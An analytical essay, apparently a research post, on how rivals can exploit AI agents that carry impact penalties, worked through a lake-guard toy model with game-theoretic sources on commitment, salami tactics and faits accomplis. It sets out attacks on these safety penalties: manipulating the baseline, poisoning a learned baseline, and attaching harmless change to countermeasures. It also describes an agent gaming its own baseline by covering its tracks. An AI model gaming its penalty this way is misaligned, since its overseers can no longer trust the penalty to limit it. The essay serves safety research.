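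The order for 60 units has two results that the rival likes. It raises the agent's measured impact, and it brings in 20 more units than the ordinary pumps could once the agent has gone. If only the higher impact were guaranteed, the order for 40 would bring in 40 units, which is less than 55. If only the 20 extra units were guaranteed, the guard would stay and the order for 40 would bring in 10 + 20 = 30, also less than 55. If both were guaranteed, the order for 40 would bring in 60 and the rival would have no reason to hire pumps. The rival therefore intends both results and is manipulating the baseline.

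The answer changes when λ = 2, because standing guard now scores 40 − 60 = −20 even under the old order, so the agent leaves without any encouragement. The rival still hires the pumps, but guaranteeing the 20 extra units would be enough to stop it. The rival is taking advantage of the agent's absence but did nothing to cause it.

Ward and colleagues also give a behavioural version of the test for cases where nobody can inspect the agent's beliefs. The town could similarly announce that, for a month, it will count standing guard as an impact of 30 and leaving as no impact, whatever the rival orders. With λ = 1, the guard would stay, and a manipulating rival would send the extra pumps back. With λ = 2, the guard would still leave, and the rival would keep the pumps. The inference assumes that the rival understands the announcement and adapts only when it benefits.

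### What a manipulator needs

*Agent Incentives* (2021) divides the question of whether an agent would try to control something into whether control would be useful and whether it is possible. Controlling the measured impact is useful to a rival if the impact-limited AI's behaviour depends on that measurement, and possible if the rival's conduct affects it. The rival then benefits from manipulation if it can predict the penalty, can commit credibly, and gains more than it gives up by making the commitment.

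The rival needs only a rough prediction. An order for 60 units drives the guard away whenever λ is above 0.8, because the penalty of 50λ then exceeds the 40 points. If λ were 0.5, the guard would stay and the rival would have wasted 5 units on pumps. The rival could find out whether λ is high enough by trying different orders and watching what the agent does.

An agent that maximises a fixed formula is unusually easy to manipulate. According to Schelling (1980), a player who makes a strategic move aims to commit to conduct that "leaves the other a simple maximization problem" whose solution suits the first player. A human watchman might stay at his post out of spite, but the agent will choose whatever maximises its formula.

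Predicting a rival well can put an agent at a disadvantage. *Factors of extortion scenarios*, an essay on the conditions that make threats work, reports an argument that the side that predicts less well can benefit, because it can make commitments that the better predictor will verify and respond to. The essay leaves open whether better prediction favours the threatener or the target overall. At the lake, changes to the standing order would not affect an agent that could never find out about it, but that agent would need some other way to estimate the baseline.

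Designers sometimes deliberately give an agent a goal that rivals can act on. In *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents*, Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues (2026) added a goal meant to draw threats away from what an agent's owner values. If the agent cares as much about someone burning $100 as about someone spending $100 on hostile advertising, a blackmailer can threaten to burn the money instead, and the owner loses nothing if the blackmailer does so. Across 101 scenarios, fine-tuning and a method that first translates the threat into an ordinary one both matched the agent's usual responses far better than a simple prompt did. The added goal draws threats away only if the other side believes the agent has it. An impact penalty is also an added goal that rivals can act on, but when a rival uses it, the town loses its guard. The scenarios were written in advance,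 so they show that designers can make an agent respond to such a goal, but they don't measure how well a live opponent would exploit it.

*An Essay on Bargaining* (Schelling, 1956) gives the classic account of credible commitment. In its example, a buyer would pay up to $20,000 for a house but wants it for $16,000. If he just says he won't go higher, the seller has little reason to believe him. But if he makes an enforceable bet with a third party that he will forfeit $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000, going higher would cost him more in total than the house is worth to him, and he only has to show the seller the bet. The commitment has to be visible and hard to undo. Schelling points out that the seller could still offer the third party a small sum to cancel the bet, so a contract may be a weaker commitment than it looks.

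In his later work, Schelling describes commitment as visibly and irreversibly reducing some of one's own payoffs. A rival could do this by signing a pump contract with a heavy cancellation fee.

An unconditional promise to act can be too simple for this purpose. Schelling distinguishes committing to an action, which has the same effect as moving first, from committing to a response that depends on what the other side does. The standing order at the lake is a conditional response, but the rival is in an easier position than someone making a typical threat. Schelling's threatener would rather not carry out the threat, and doesn't have to if it works. When the pumping order works, the guard leaves and the crew pumps, which is what the rival wanted. The rival may therefore need no commitment beyond hiring the pumps.

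The pumps cost 5 units and bring the rival 50 more than it would otherwise get. If they cost more than 50, the rival would do better to keep the old order. Commitment is not always profitable. *Computing Optimal Commitments to Strategies and Outcome-Conditional Utility Transfers* (2024) notes that a leader that commits to a single action may do worse than in ordinary play, even if it picks the best one, but a leader that can commit to choosing at random among actions always does at least as well as in its best equilibrium.

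### A yardstick for the damage

Game theorists measure how vulnerable a policy is by its exploitability. *Approximate Exploitability* (Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues, 2020) defines this as the policy's performance against its worst-case opponent. *Modular Discovery of General Game-Playing Algorithms with Large Language Models* (2026) uses a version that averages how much each player could gain by switching to a best response. According to the same paper, testing against fixed opponents can reward brittle agents that a better opponent would beat. The same concern applies to testing against the scripted humans in the gridworlds.

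The loss that matters for an impact-limited agent is the loss to its principal, whoever the agent works for. The agent's own score can understate this loss. When the rival orders 60 units instead of 40, the agent's score falls only from 10 to 0, while the town loses 50 more units of water. The rival wants water and has no interest in hurting the town for its own sake, so it is not a worst-case opponent.

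A new yardstick, adapted from exploitability and not taken from any published work, is

E(λ) = L(λ) − L(0)

L(λ) is the principal's loss when the rival best-responds to the penalised agent, and L(0) is the loss when the rival best-responds to the same agent without the penalty. In the example, the unpenalised guard stays whatever the order is, so the rival takes 10 units. With λ = 1, the rival takes 60, so E is 60 − 10 = 50.

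E includes some losses that don't come from manipulation. For example, E is also 50 when λ = 2, although the agent then leaves of its own accord. The agent's caution accounts for 30 of those units, since the town would lose 40 instead of 10 even if the rival kept its old order. The other 20 come from the rival bringing extra pumps because it expects no guard. E therefore measures how much opportunity the penalty gives a rival, and we still need the test of intention to tell how the rival used it.

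The comparison also leaves out the reason for having a penalty, which is that an unpenalised agent may be unsafe. For example, it could protect the lake so aggressively that it wrecks the pump house and floods a road. If L covers only water, E leaves out the benefit of preventing this damage. Suppose instead that L covers everything and the damage is as bad for the town as losing 70 units. L(0) is then 80 and E is 60 − 80 = −20, so the town is better off with the penalty even though the rival exploits it.

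Finding the rival's best response is hard outside toy examples. Timbers and colleagues point out that calculating it exactly requires going through the entire game tree, so they train an opponent to find weaknesses instead. In large games, this opponent learned to exploit an agent built with AlphaZero, DeepMind's game-playing system. Designers could test a penalised agent in a similar way, though the trained opponent might miss some weaknesses.

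### Four similar cases

Ordinary deterrence doesn't depend on the impact penalty. Suppose the rival locks its pump house and promises to sue anyone who breaks in, and the agent stays out because the town would have to pay damages. The agent would stay out even with λ = 0. Schelling describes a threat to fight if attacked as no more than a statement of one's own incentives, and notes that both sides benefit if the threat works.

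People can change the agent's measured impact unintentionally by adapting to what it does. A farmer sees that the guard keeps the lake full and plants rice, which would die if the lake ran low. Standing guard now also saves the rice, so its measured impact rises. The farmer would have planted the rice even if the agent had no penalty. Ward and colleagues give the example of a man who burns down his garage for the insurance money, knowing that the fire will destroy a neighbour's car. He doesn't intend to destroy the car, because he would still want to start the fire if he were sure the car would be destroyed anyway. The farmer's rice could still cause the guard to leave, harming the town as much as a manipulator would.

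An agent can also game its own baseline. Lindner and colleagues compare offsetting to an agent covering its tracks. At the lake, an agent with a stepwise baseline and no rollouts could hang a leaking bucket on the valve's lever so that the valve swings shut an hour later. Once the bucket is in place, the valve will close even if the agent does nothing more, so the closing incurs no penalty. No rival is involved, and the designers can deal with the problem by changing the agent.

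Tampering with sensors or with the agent's world model gives the agent false beliefs. A rival might jam the lake's gauge at 90 while it pumps, which would fool an unpenalised agent too. In the manipulation described above, the agent's beliefs are all true. The rival has hired the pumps and would take 60 units, so better sensors would not help. A bluff about the order is also manipulation, because the rival makes the announcement for its effect on measured impact, but better information would defeat the bluff.

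### Baselines learned from data

The distinction between manipulation and tampering is less clear when the agent learns its baseline from records of past behaviour. Suppose the town withdraws the guard without warning on a few days of a two-week trial, and trains a model on the lake levels that follow. A rival that keeps extra pumps ready throughout the trial can take 60 units on each of those days. The model learns a baseline of 40, and the agent then stays away.

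If the rival keeps the pumps and goes on taking 60 units, the model is accurate. The rival has made the same commitment as before, but has demonstrated it instead of announcing it. If a neighbour lent the pumps only for the trial, the rival takes 40 units from then on and the learned baseline is wrong. The rival has then corrupted the agent's world model without touching its sensors or software. If the model kept learning, it would adjust to the lake now ending the day at 60, and the agent would send the guard back, so this version works only while the town leaves the model unchanged.

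Research on data poisoning suggests that such attacks are possible but not always easy. In *Implicit Poisoning Attacks in Two-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Mohammadi, Nöther and colleagues (2023) study an attacker that controls one agent while another learns alongside it. The attacker changes its own agent's behaviour so that the learner's best response becomes the policy the attacker wants, without directly altering the learner's rewards or observations. It also tries to keep its agent's behaviour as close to normal as possible. If the learner trains on stored data, the attacker can do this while someone else collects the data, without any access to the training itself.

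Attackers who can rewrite a learner's rewards without limit can always force the policy they want. Mohammadi and colleagues prove that an attacker who works only through another agent's behaviour may have no successful attack, and that deciding whether one exists is NP-hard, so no known efficient method works in every case. They built two algorithms that found effective attacks in their experiments. Their learner had no impact penalty, and the attacks targeted its whole policy. A rival at the lake has a simpler task because it only needs to push one learned number below 50.

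## Staying below the agent's threshold and creating accomplished facts

In the examples so far, the rivals at the lake changed what would happen if the guard did nothing. A rival can also leave that baseline unchanged and take so little water at a time that stopping it isn't worth the penalty. Or it can finish a change before the guard responds and make reversing it carry a large penalty. Diplomats call this a fait accompli, or accomplished fact. Both methods work because a response usually affects more than the water it saves.

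### The smallest taking worth resisting

Each unit of water saved is again worth w = 2 to the agent. The guard can stop the pump by slamming an old valve shut, but this now bursts a pipe, which counts as k = 10 units of collateral change. If the guard does nothing, the pump takes x units.

Under either inaction baseline, doing nothing scores 0. Closing the valve earns wx and brings a penalty of λ(x + k), because the saved water and the burst pipe are both deviations. The guard therefore resists only if wx is larger than λ(x + k), which means

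x > λk / (w − λ)

provided that w is larger than λ. With λ = 1, the threshold is 10 units. Stopping a taking of 9 would earn 18 points with a penalty of 19, so the guard lets the water go.

The threshold climbs steeply as λ approaches w, from 30 at λ = 1.5 to 190 at λ = 1.9. The lake holds only 100 units, so at λ = 1.9 the rival could pump it dry without the guard resisting. Once λ reaches w, saving water no longer adds to the score, so the guard never resists, however much the rival takes.

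Turner and colleagues found a similar cut-off in their gridworlds. Reaching the goal earned their AUP agent 1 point but also ended the episode, which removed all its other abilities. After scaling, that loss counted as exactly 1, so finishing the task scored 1 − λ. No agent with λ above 1 finished by reaching the goal. They suggested that designers could lower λ until the agent becomes effective, which reduces the risk of deploying one that isn't cautious enough.

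A rival can exploit that way of choosing λ. If the designers test the guard on takings of 30 units and lower λ until it starts to resist, they will stop just below 1.5. The guard will then pass the test but ignore almost any taking smaller than 30 units. An unpenalised guard would resist every taking, so if we count only water, the penalty lets the rival take nearly 30 units that it could not otherwise have had.

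A rival that doesn't know λ may gamble. If it thinks λ is equally likely to be 1 or 1.5, it can safely take 10 units, or it can try for 30 and succeed half the time. The gamble is worth 15 units on average, so the rival will try it unless it would lose more than 10 units by failing. *Causes of War* (Baliga and Sjöström, 2024) similarly finds that even if two states can write and enforce any contract, the best bargaining strategy may include creating a fait accompli at a calculated risk of war.

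### When small takings add up

A rival that wants more than 10 units might take 9 today and 9 tomorrow. Suppose the water sits in a holding tank, and closing the valve sends all of it back to the lake but still bursts only one pipe. The guard does nothing after the first day. After the second, returning 18 units earns 36 points with a penalty of 18 + 10 = 28, so the guard acts and the rival loses everything, including the 9 units it could have kept by stopping after the first day.

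Now suppose the rival moves each load into a new underground tank overnight and builds a shed on top. To get a load back, the guard would have to knock down the shed, which causes 100 units of collateral change. Returning one load earns 18 points with a penalty of 109, and returning two earns 36 with a penalty of 218. The guard no longer gains by waiting, because each extra load adds more to the penalty than to the points. After eleven nights, the rival has 99 units and the lake has 1.

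Splitting a large taking into small ones therefore works only if the rival locks in each one before starting the next. The threshold applies to everything that a single response can return, and once the earlier takings are locked in, a response with a low penalty can return only the latest. A rival that can finish a large taking before the guard reaches the valve doesn't need small steps. The guard would let a single overnight taking of 60 units stand if it had to knock down a shed to return it, since returning it would earn 120 points but incur a penalty of 160.

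The guard in this calculation judges each taking on its own. But if bursting the pipe would permanently disable the pump, the response also saves whatever the rival would have taken later. Let F be the number of later units the guard expects to save. The guard then resists whenever x + F is above the threshold. If each taking is 9 units and the threshold is 10, the guard resists when it sees more than a one-in-nine chance of a second taking. The rival can avoid this by laying a new pipe each time, so that no response prevents more than one taking, or by making each taking look like the final one.

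### Small steps between states

Political scientists have studied the same tactic among governments. *Salami Tactics* (2021) defines salami tactics as the repeated use of limited faits accomplis to gain influence at an adversary's expense without provoking major retaliation. The name comes from the Hungarian Communist leader Mátyás Rákosi, who claimed in the late 1940s that he had got his opponents to slice off parts of their own party like salami.

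In the first stage of the article's model, an aggressor decides whether to change the situation on the ground. In the second, the defender either accepts the change or retaliates by punishing the aggressor and perhaps reversing the change. The defender accepts if it expects to lose more by retaliating than it would save in present and future influence. The guard's rule has the same structure, where k is the main loss from retaliating, x is the present loss from accepting, and F is the future loss.

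In the model, salami tactics appeal most to an aggressor when retaliation would be damaging, reversal is unlikely, the move itself takes little effort, the defender has little fear of further moves, and the aggressor expects more gains to follow. Aggressors can influence several of these conditions by building things that nobody can remove without a fight, or by insisting that a patrol crossed the line by mistake or that private citizens seized the land. At the lake, the rival might blame a faulty float switch. A guard that believed this would set F close to zero and accept the loss of the 9 units.

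*First They Came for the Others* (Che, Huang and Lim, 2026) models an attacker with several potential victims. Bystanders see an attack on one target and have to infer whether the attacker has a local grievance or is starting a campaign. If they conclude that it is local, they stay out and the isolated victim surrenders. This is more likely when the victims' fates are less closely linked. Suppose the rival draws from several towns' lakes, each with its own guard. Each guard would count only the later takings from its own lake, so it might be that no guard has enough reason to respond, even if the takings from all the lakes together would justify a response.

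States have often gained land by acting first. *Wanna Conquer Some Territory?* (The National Interest, 2018) reports that the political scientist Dan Altman counted 112 land grabs by fait accompli between 1918 and 2016, while states obtained territory through threats only 13 times. In the Army War College's *Defining and Deterring Faits Accomplis*, a speaker gives Russia's seizure of Crimea in 2014 as the classic example. Ukraine lost about 10,000 square miles, two million citizens and nearly all its navy, with one Ukrainian casualty. A fait accompli can also be non-military and happen in a single step. War on the Rocks mentions Egypt's nationalisation of the Suez Canal in 1956 as such a case. It also reports that Ahmer Tarar explains military faits accomplis by a commitment problem, in which the sides can't rely on each other's promises about later actions.

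The count of 112 covers only land that changed hands, so we can use it to see how states gained territory but not to estimate how likely a new attempt is to succeed. Salami tactics fail when the aggressor misjudges how much the defender values the target, or when the defender decides to demonstrate its resolve. New Books Network's *Dan Altman, "Taking Territory"*, an interview about Altman's 2026 book, describes miscalculated faits accomplis as the cause of many wars since 1945. The rival at the lake runs less risk of miscalculating, because it can test the guard's fixed formula by taking different amounts.

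States that seize territory are also an imperfect match for the rival. *Why Territorial Disputes Escalate* (Altman and Lee, 2022) argues that the material or ethnic value of disputed land largely fails to explain seizures since 1945. Many seem to come from career incentives within militaries, where people seize territory in order to be seen doing it. The record is therefore good evidence that small finished changes often stand, but weaker evidence that those who make them have worked out how much the other side will tolerate.

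*Red lines and faits accomplis in interstate coercion and crisis* (Altman, 2015) treats a crisis as a contest between a challenger who tries to make gains by fait accompli and an adversary who sets red lines to prevent them. Lines with grey areas are especially vulnerable. The guard's line has no grey area because it comes from a formula, but it allows the first 10 units.

### Changes that the stepwise baseline absorbs

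When the agent's own earlier action made it possible for another agent to take something, the stepwise inaction baseline includes that taking, but the initial inaction baseline does not.

This is why the agent in Krakovna and colleagues' open-door example has no reason to shut out the wind that will break the vase. The same thing can happen when an agent earns a reward for driving along a straight road to its destination. It has to accelerate to get moving, and after that, doing nothing keeps the car at the same speed. Suppose a pedestrian is crossing at a red light further on.

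With a rollout, the agent is penalized for the predicted collision when it accelerates, whether or not it later stops. By the time it nears the crossing, the car will hit the pedestrian if the agent does nothing, so driving on adds no further penalty, while braking may add one. Under the initial inaction baseline, the car never left and the pedestrian is unhurt, so the agent has a reason to stop.

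A rival could take the place of the wind. Suppose it sends a delivery lorry to the lake, the guard opens the gate, and a crew with a hose slips in behind the lorry to take 9 units. The crew couldn't have got in if the guard had left the gate shut, and throwing them out would burst a pipe, with k = 10 as before. Under the stepwise baseline, the gate is already open and the crew will take the 9 units if the guard does nothing. Stopping them scores 18 − 19 = −1, so the guard leaves them alone.

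Under the initial inaction baseline, the lake would still hold 100 units. If we ignore the gate itself, letting the crew carry on scores −9 and stopping them scores 18 − 10 = 8, so the guard stops them. In general, the guard resists a taking that its own action made possible if wx − λk is larger than −λx, which means x must exceed λk / (w + λ), or about 3.3 units here. If the guard uses a stepwise baseline instead, a rival can therefore gain by getting it to take some innocent first step.

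Turner and colleagues describe each baseline as an assumption about how the world comes to suit what the designers really want. For the starting-state baseline, the assumption is that somebody arranged the world well at the outset. For the stepwise baseline, the assumption is that processes around the agent keep rearranging the world in response to what the agent does. That is reasonable if those processes are colleagues tidying up after a robot, but a rival also responds to the agent, and does so for its own benefit.

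The initial inaction baseline has a different weakness over long periods. Suppose the rival's standing order is to take 9 units a day if nobody stops it, and the guard can now prevent this without bursting anything. After ten days, the baseline lake is down to 10 units and the real one is still full. If the guard incurs the penalty every day, it earns 18 points a day for the water it saves, but the penalty is 9 on the first day, 18 on the second and 27 on the third. The guard's daily score is therefore negative from the third day, even though the rival has taken no water.

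Naiff and Goel discuss a middle course in which the agent chooses a plan for a fixed number of steps and compares it with doing nothing over the same period. The agent can then offset some short-term effects, for example by closing the door on its way out. The comparison still does not cover effects that arrive after the period ends. If the period were one day, the crew could come in behind the lorry, hide in a shed overnight, and start pumping once the open gate had become part of the new baseline.

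Researchers still use the stepwise baseline in its simple form. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025) uses it because it doesn't penalise the same action more than once and because doing nothing brings no penalty. The second property is a problem for a guard watching the crew unroll its hose, because the guard incurs no penalty for doing nothing.

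### Paying to have fewer options

Another objection to the stepwise baseline is that it is dynamically inconsistent, meaning an agent would sometimes accept a penalty to restrict its own later choices. In the example used to support this, a robot on a grid earns a reward for reaching a blue button, and an AUP penalty tracks how easily it could reach a red one. The direct route takes eight steps but brings a higher penalty than a detour of 46 steps. If the robot can block itself from moving south for a while, it does better than on either route. It incurs one penalty for losing the ability to reach the red button soon, then walks straight to the blue button without further penalty.

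The robot never intended to go south, and it gives up that option only because the penalty depends on what it could do. Anyone who controls the means of restricting the robot could charge for the service.

Armstrong (2020), in *Why is the impact penalty time-inconsistent?*, attributed the inconsistency to any penalty that depends on the best the agent could achieve with its available actions, as AUP does, and not to restarting the baseline at every step, as the objection suggests. The inconsistency can arise under the other baselines too. A stepwise penalty that depends only on the previous and current states of the world is an ordinary reward function, and it gives the agent no reason to restrict its own future actions.

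Armstrong noted, however, that losing the ability to go south can be described as a change in the robot's state instead of its set of actions. The robot then counts as formally consistent, but it still has a reason to make itself unable to go south.

The lake guard is safe from this as long as its penalty counts water and pipes. An AUP guard might not be, because carrying the key to the valve increases what it could do, and AUP penalizes that. A rival could offer to look after the key so that the guard can patrol with a smaller penalty, then start pumping once the guard can no longer close the valve. The guard would have helped create the accomplished fact. A commenter on Armstrong's post pointed out that the trick depends on who calculates the penalty. If an outside system keeps calculating it as though the agent still had all its actions, the agent gains nothing by giving some up.

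### Measuring from the starting state

The starting-state baseline makes the guard much less tolerant. If the lake was full when the agent began, a taking of x units counts as a deviation, so doing nothing scores −λx. Closing the valve scores wx − λk, since only the burst pipe then differs from the starting state. The threshold is λk / (w + λ), the same as for the crew at the gate under the initial inaction baseline, but here it applies to every taking after the agent begins.

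| Penalty weight λ | Threshold with an inaction baseline | Threshold with a starting-state baseline |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 3.3 |
| 1.5 | 30 | 4.3 |
| 1.9 | 190, more than the lake holds | 4.9 |
| 3 | The guard never resists | 6 |

With a starting-state baseline, a heavier penalty still makes the guard more tolerant, but the threshold never rises above k. The rival can still take small amounts and lock them in, but more slowly. With λ = 1, it could take only 3 units at a time and would need 33 nights instead of 11 to remove 99 units, giving the guard more chances to notice a pattern.

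The rival can also act before the agent starts. If it takes 9 units the night before, the starting state is a lake of 91 units, and returning the water counts as a deviation from that state. Closing the valve then scores 18 − 19 = −1, and the threshold for changes made before the start is again 10. If an operator restarted the agent every morning and recorded a new starting state, the rival could do this every night.

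The rival can also exploit the kind of interference seen in the sushi world. If a farmer draws 15 units that the town does not want to keep, the guard scores −15 for allowing it and −10 for slamming the valve, so it slams the valve and bursts the town's pipe. A rival that wants the town to get rid of its guard could encourage the farmer. It could even pour 15 units into the lake, and the guard would burst a pipe to drain them if that were the only way to restore the old level.

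### A reputation for responding

The threshold ignores deterrence, so it may be too pessimistic when λ is below 2. If the guard slams the valve over 9 units today, the rival may not try again tomorrow. With λ = 1, that response lowers the guard's score by 1 point now, and each unit it later saves through deterrence adds w − λ = 1. Deterring a single later taking of 9 units is enough to justify the response, and no second pipe has to burst. An agent that plans ahead could work this out. If λ is 2 or more, the water saved by a reputation for responding adds nothing to the agent's score, so the agent has no reason to build one.

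A reputation also depends on what the rival believes. Suppose the rival knows λ and everyone knows which taking will be the last. The guard would lose a point by responding to that taking, so the rival goes ahead. Responding to the taking before it therefore can't deter the last one, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier taking. The guard can avoid this problem if the contest has no known end. Uncertainty about λ also helps, since a guard that responds to small takings gives the rival reason to think that λ is low. Predictable restraint weakens the guard's reputation. In simulated nuclear crises between language models, *AI Arms and Influence* (2026) found that GPT-5.2 became credibly non-threatening and invited aggression.

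Deterrence is harder when the guard can't see exactly how much the rival has taken. *Unobserved-Offers Bargaining* (Wolitzky, 2022) models a claimant who takes a share of a resource and a responder who sees only a noisy signal of that share. The responder either accepts or starts a conflict that destroys the value for both. If they play once, the claimant takes everything in any equilibrium where the responder ever accepts. The responder gains nothing whether it accepts or fights, and it sometimes fights.

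Repeated play can restrain the claimant if both sides see the signal and it is informative enough. The responder fights whenever the signal passes a fixed threshold. If it fails to fight after such a signal, both sides know that deterrence has failed, and permanent conflict may follow, so the responder has a reason to fight. If only the responder sees the signal, it can choose not to fight without the claimant knowing that the threshold was passed, and for a large class of strategies the claimant cannot be deterred from taking everything. Wolitzky gets the same main results in versions closer to salami tactics, where claims can only grow or where a conflict, once begun, never ends. These results give the town a reason to put the lake's gauge where the rival can read it too.

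The town could also arrange for some responses to happen without the guard. NSI (2018), in slides on Altman's research, describes tripwires as often the best tool for deterring faits accomplis, citing West Berlin as the precedent. It also warns that a clearly declared policy is no cure-all. At the lake, a tripwire could be an automatic valve, installed before the guard begins, that closes when anyone takes more than 2 units. Under both inaction baselines, the valve would close even if the guard did nothing, so the guard is not penalized for its effects.

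An automatic response still has to be proportionate enough for the town to leave it switched on. *Conflicts that Leave Something to Chance* (2025) argues that no state would intentionally launch a strategic nuclear strike unless it faced a threat to its existence, so the threat of one cannot deter every smaller challenge. A response that causes less collateral change is more useful against small takings. If the town replaced the old pipe so that closing the valve caused only 1 unit of collateral change, the guard's threshold at λ = 1 would fall from 10 units to 1. The rival benefits from a higher threshold, and may be able to raise it by making the response more damaging.

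## Making effective countermeasures look high-impact

With λ = 1, the guard lets the rival take up to 10 units of water, because closing the valve would burst an old pipe and the burst counts as 10 units of change. The rival did not lay that pipe, but it can arrange for closing the valve to cause other changes.

### Attaching change to the response

Suppose the rival owns a field of boulders, and each boulder counts as one unit of change if someone grinds it into gravel. Nobody in the town cares about the boulders. The rival wires a rock crusher to the valve, so that closing the valve makes the crusher grind up y of them. If the guard does nothing, the boulders stay whole, so they are whole in the baseline too. Closing the valve on a taking of x units now scores wx − λ(x + k + y), and the guard resists only if

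x > λ(k + y) / (w − λ)

With w = 2, k = 10 and λ = 1, the threshold is 10 + y, so threatening forty boulders is enough to let the rival take 50 units. Closing the valve would earn the guard 100 points but bring a penalty of 50 + 10 + 40 = 100, so the guard gains nothing by closing it. The rival gets its 50 units without ever running the crusher and only has to keep the machine ready.

Each boulder raises the threshold by λ / (w − λ), so the same threat protects more water when the guard is more cautious (has a higher λ). At λ = 1.5, each boulder protects 3 more units, and 24 boulders protect the entire lake. A starting-state baseline weakens the threat, since the guard also loses points for letting the water go. The threshold becomes λ(k + y) / (w + λ), which is about 17 units for 40 boulders at λ = 1. But the rival could still protect the whole lake with 290 boulders, and boulders may be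 cheap.

The rival loses out if it misjudges λ. If λ were really 0.5, the guard would close the valve in response to a taking of 50, and the rival would lose both the water and the boulders. A machine also makes a better threat than a crew with hammers, because a crew might not bother to crush the boulders once the valve is shut and the rival gains nothing from gravel.

The attached change should also be hard to undo. Suppose the rival threatened to repaint 40 fence panels instead. Under the initial inaction baseline, with the penalty due at the end of the day, the guard could close the valve, paint the panels their old colour and finish with a score of 40. Under the stepwise baseline with rollouts, the threat to repaint would be enough to deter the guard, because the guard incurs the penalty when it closes the valve, and restoring the old colour later would not reduce it.

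Sometimes bystanders cause the extra change. Daniel Filan's *Test cases for impact regularisation methods* describes an agent that paints a car pink. The owner notices and posts about it online, which alters many computers and people's memories in ways that are hard to reverse. Under some impact penalties, the agent does better if it tricks the owner into not noticing. At the lake, the rival could pay the local newspaper to put every valve closure on its front page.

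Lindner and colleagues describe a version of this problem that occurs naturally. In a chaotic system such as the weather, almost any action changes almost everything later on, so a penalty either stops the agent from acting or, with λ low enough to let it act, fails to prevent real side effects. They add that this matters less when only unusual actions, such as firing a weapon, have chaotic results. However, a rival can choose which action has chaotic results, and will choose the guard's most useful one. Lindner and colleagues also expect the problem to be worst for agents that predict consequences well; a guard that didn't understand the wiring would close the valve.

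One of their suggestions is to compare the probabilities of outcomes instead of two particular histories, so that outside disturbances average out. That might deal with the weather, but it would not help with the crusher, which runs whenever the guard closes the valve and never otherwise.

### Charging for boulders that stay whole

The rival may not even have to put any boulders at risk. It could rebuild the valve so that closing it takes two pulls of a lever. The first pull releases the crusher's brake, and the second closes the valve and puts the brake back on before the crusher has started. A guard that makes both pulls saves the water, bursts the pipe and leaves every boulder intact.

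In rollouts under the stepwise baseline, the guard does nothing after its current action. The first pull therefore brings a penalty of 40, for the boulders that the crusher would grind if the guard stopped there. After that pull, ground boulders are the default outcome, so the second pull brings a penalty of 100 for saving 40 boulders, saving 50 units of water and bursting a pipe. The total penalty of 140 exceeds the reward of 100, so the guard leaves the lever alone. Under the initial inaction baseline, the penalty for the finished job would be 60.

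Lindner and colleagues compare this kind of rollout to judging a jump without letting the agent plan its landing. They propose simulating the agent's actual policy instead. In this example, that would remove the boulders from the penalty for the first pull but not the second. Filan's list includes a similar case, in which an agent has built most of a nuclear power plant that will soon start running and will leak radiation unless the agent adds the safety features. A stepwise baseline gives the agent no reason to add them, as with the open door.

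### Why this is not ordinary deterrence

A guard with no impact penalty (λ = 0) scores 2x for closing the valve, whatever happens to the boulders. The rival could deter it only by threatening something the guard values. Suppose the rival replaces the crusher with a drain that spills z units of the rescued water into a ravine when the valve closes. This guard still gains by closing the valve whenever z is less than x, so the rival can protect its theft of 50 units only if it can destroy 50.

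Each boulder lowers the penalised guard's score for resisting by λ. Each spilled unit of water lowers it by only w − λ, because the guard loses w in reward but the spill also brings the lake closer to the baseline, which reduces the penalty by λ. With w = 2, a boulder and a unit of water deter the guard equally at λ = 1. At λ = 1.5, a boulder lowers the score by 1.5 and a unit of water by 0.5, so the guard is three times as sensitive to a boulder as to the loss of a unit of the water it is meant to protect. A boulder deters the guard more than a unit of water whenever λ is more than half of w.

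So the rival can deter an impact-limited agent with changes that harm no one. Carrying out such a threat takes few resources and probably breaks no law, which makes the threat more believable.

### Blockades and restored options

Attainable utility preservation (AUP) measures changes in how well the agent could achieve its auxiliary goals, so boulders matter only if they affect that ability. A rival can change the guard's abilities instead.

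Suppose an AUP guard has one auxiliary goal, and it can attain at most 0.9 on that goal while the road to the far shore is open. The rival chains a gate across the road, which lowers the maximum to 0.4. The guard has one chance to cut the chain before the rival replaces the gate with a wall. The maximum stays at 0.4 if the guard does nothing and returns to 0.9 if it cuts the chain, so the deviation is |0.9 − 0.4| = 0.5. Cutting the chain only restores what the guard could attain before the rival acted, but the penalty is as large as if the guard had blocked an open road itself.

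Scaling can make the penalty larger. If the guard divides by what it could attain by doing nothing, the penalty for lifting the blockade is 0.5 / 0.4 = 1.25, while the penalty for blocking the open road would have been 0.5 / 0.9, or about 0.56. A tighter blockade that left the guard with 0.1 would raise the penalty for lifting it to 8. The rival still needs the deadline, because if the guard could cut the chain just as easily tomorrow, doing nothing today would leave nearly 0.9 within reach and the penalty would be close to zero, unless the guard used rollouts that ran past its last chance to cut the chain.

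The penalty for cutting the chain also depends on the baseline. If the baseline is the starting state, before the blockade, cutting the chain removes a deviation from it. The initial inaction baseline gives the same penalty as the stepwise one if the rival would have closed the road anyway. If the rival closed it in response to something the guard did, the road is open in the initial inaction baseline, so the guard can reopen it without penalty.

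AUP is designed to penalise gains. Alex Turner proposed the measure in a 2018 forum post, *Towards a new impact measure*, and wrote in a later review of the post that he regarded power-seeking as the worst part of goal-directed behaviour. A reader asked whether the measure would penalise an agent more for seizing control or for letting people put it in a box. Turner answered that it would penalise seizing control more, because the agent goes in the box by default.

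That is the right answer when the people with the box are the agent's overseers. Another commenter pointed out that the off-switch in Turner's test world could represent either a supervisor's signal, which the agent should respect, or an obstacle, which it should remove. Penalising every gain in ability gives the wrong behaviour if the switch is an obstacle, and the agent can't tell which it is without knowing where it came from. A rival's gate is an obstacle, but the formula doesn't distinguish it from a restriction imposed by the town.

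AUP also exposes the guard to some odd threats. The rival could rig the valve so that closing it unlocks a cabinet with the keys to every other valve in the district. An ordinary guard would welcome the keys or not care about them, but an AUP guard might leave the valve open to avoid gaining them. Or the rival could promise to campaign for the guard's removal each time the guard acts. One critic of Turner's proposal worried that if nearly every action makes people slightly more likely to turn the agent off, the agent will be able to do almost nothing useful.

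Relative reachability handles the simple blockade better because it doesn't penalize gains in reachability. Suppose the guard can reach four of ten states with the road closed and nine with it open. If cutting the chain leaves the original four reachable, every term in the sum is zero, so the guard restores its options without penalty.

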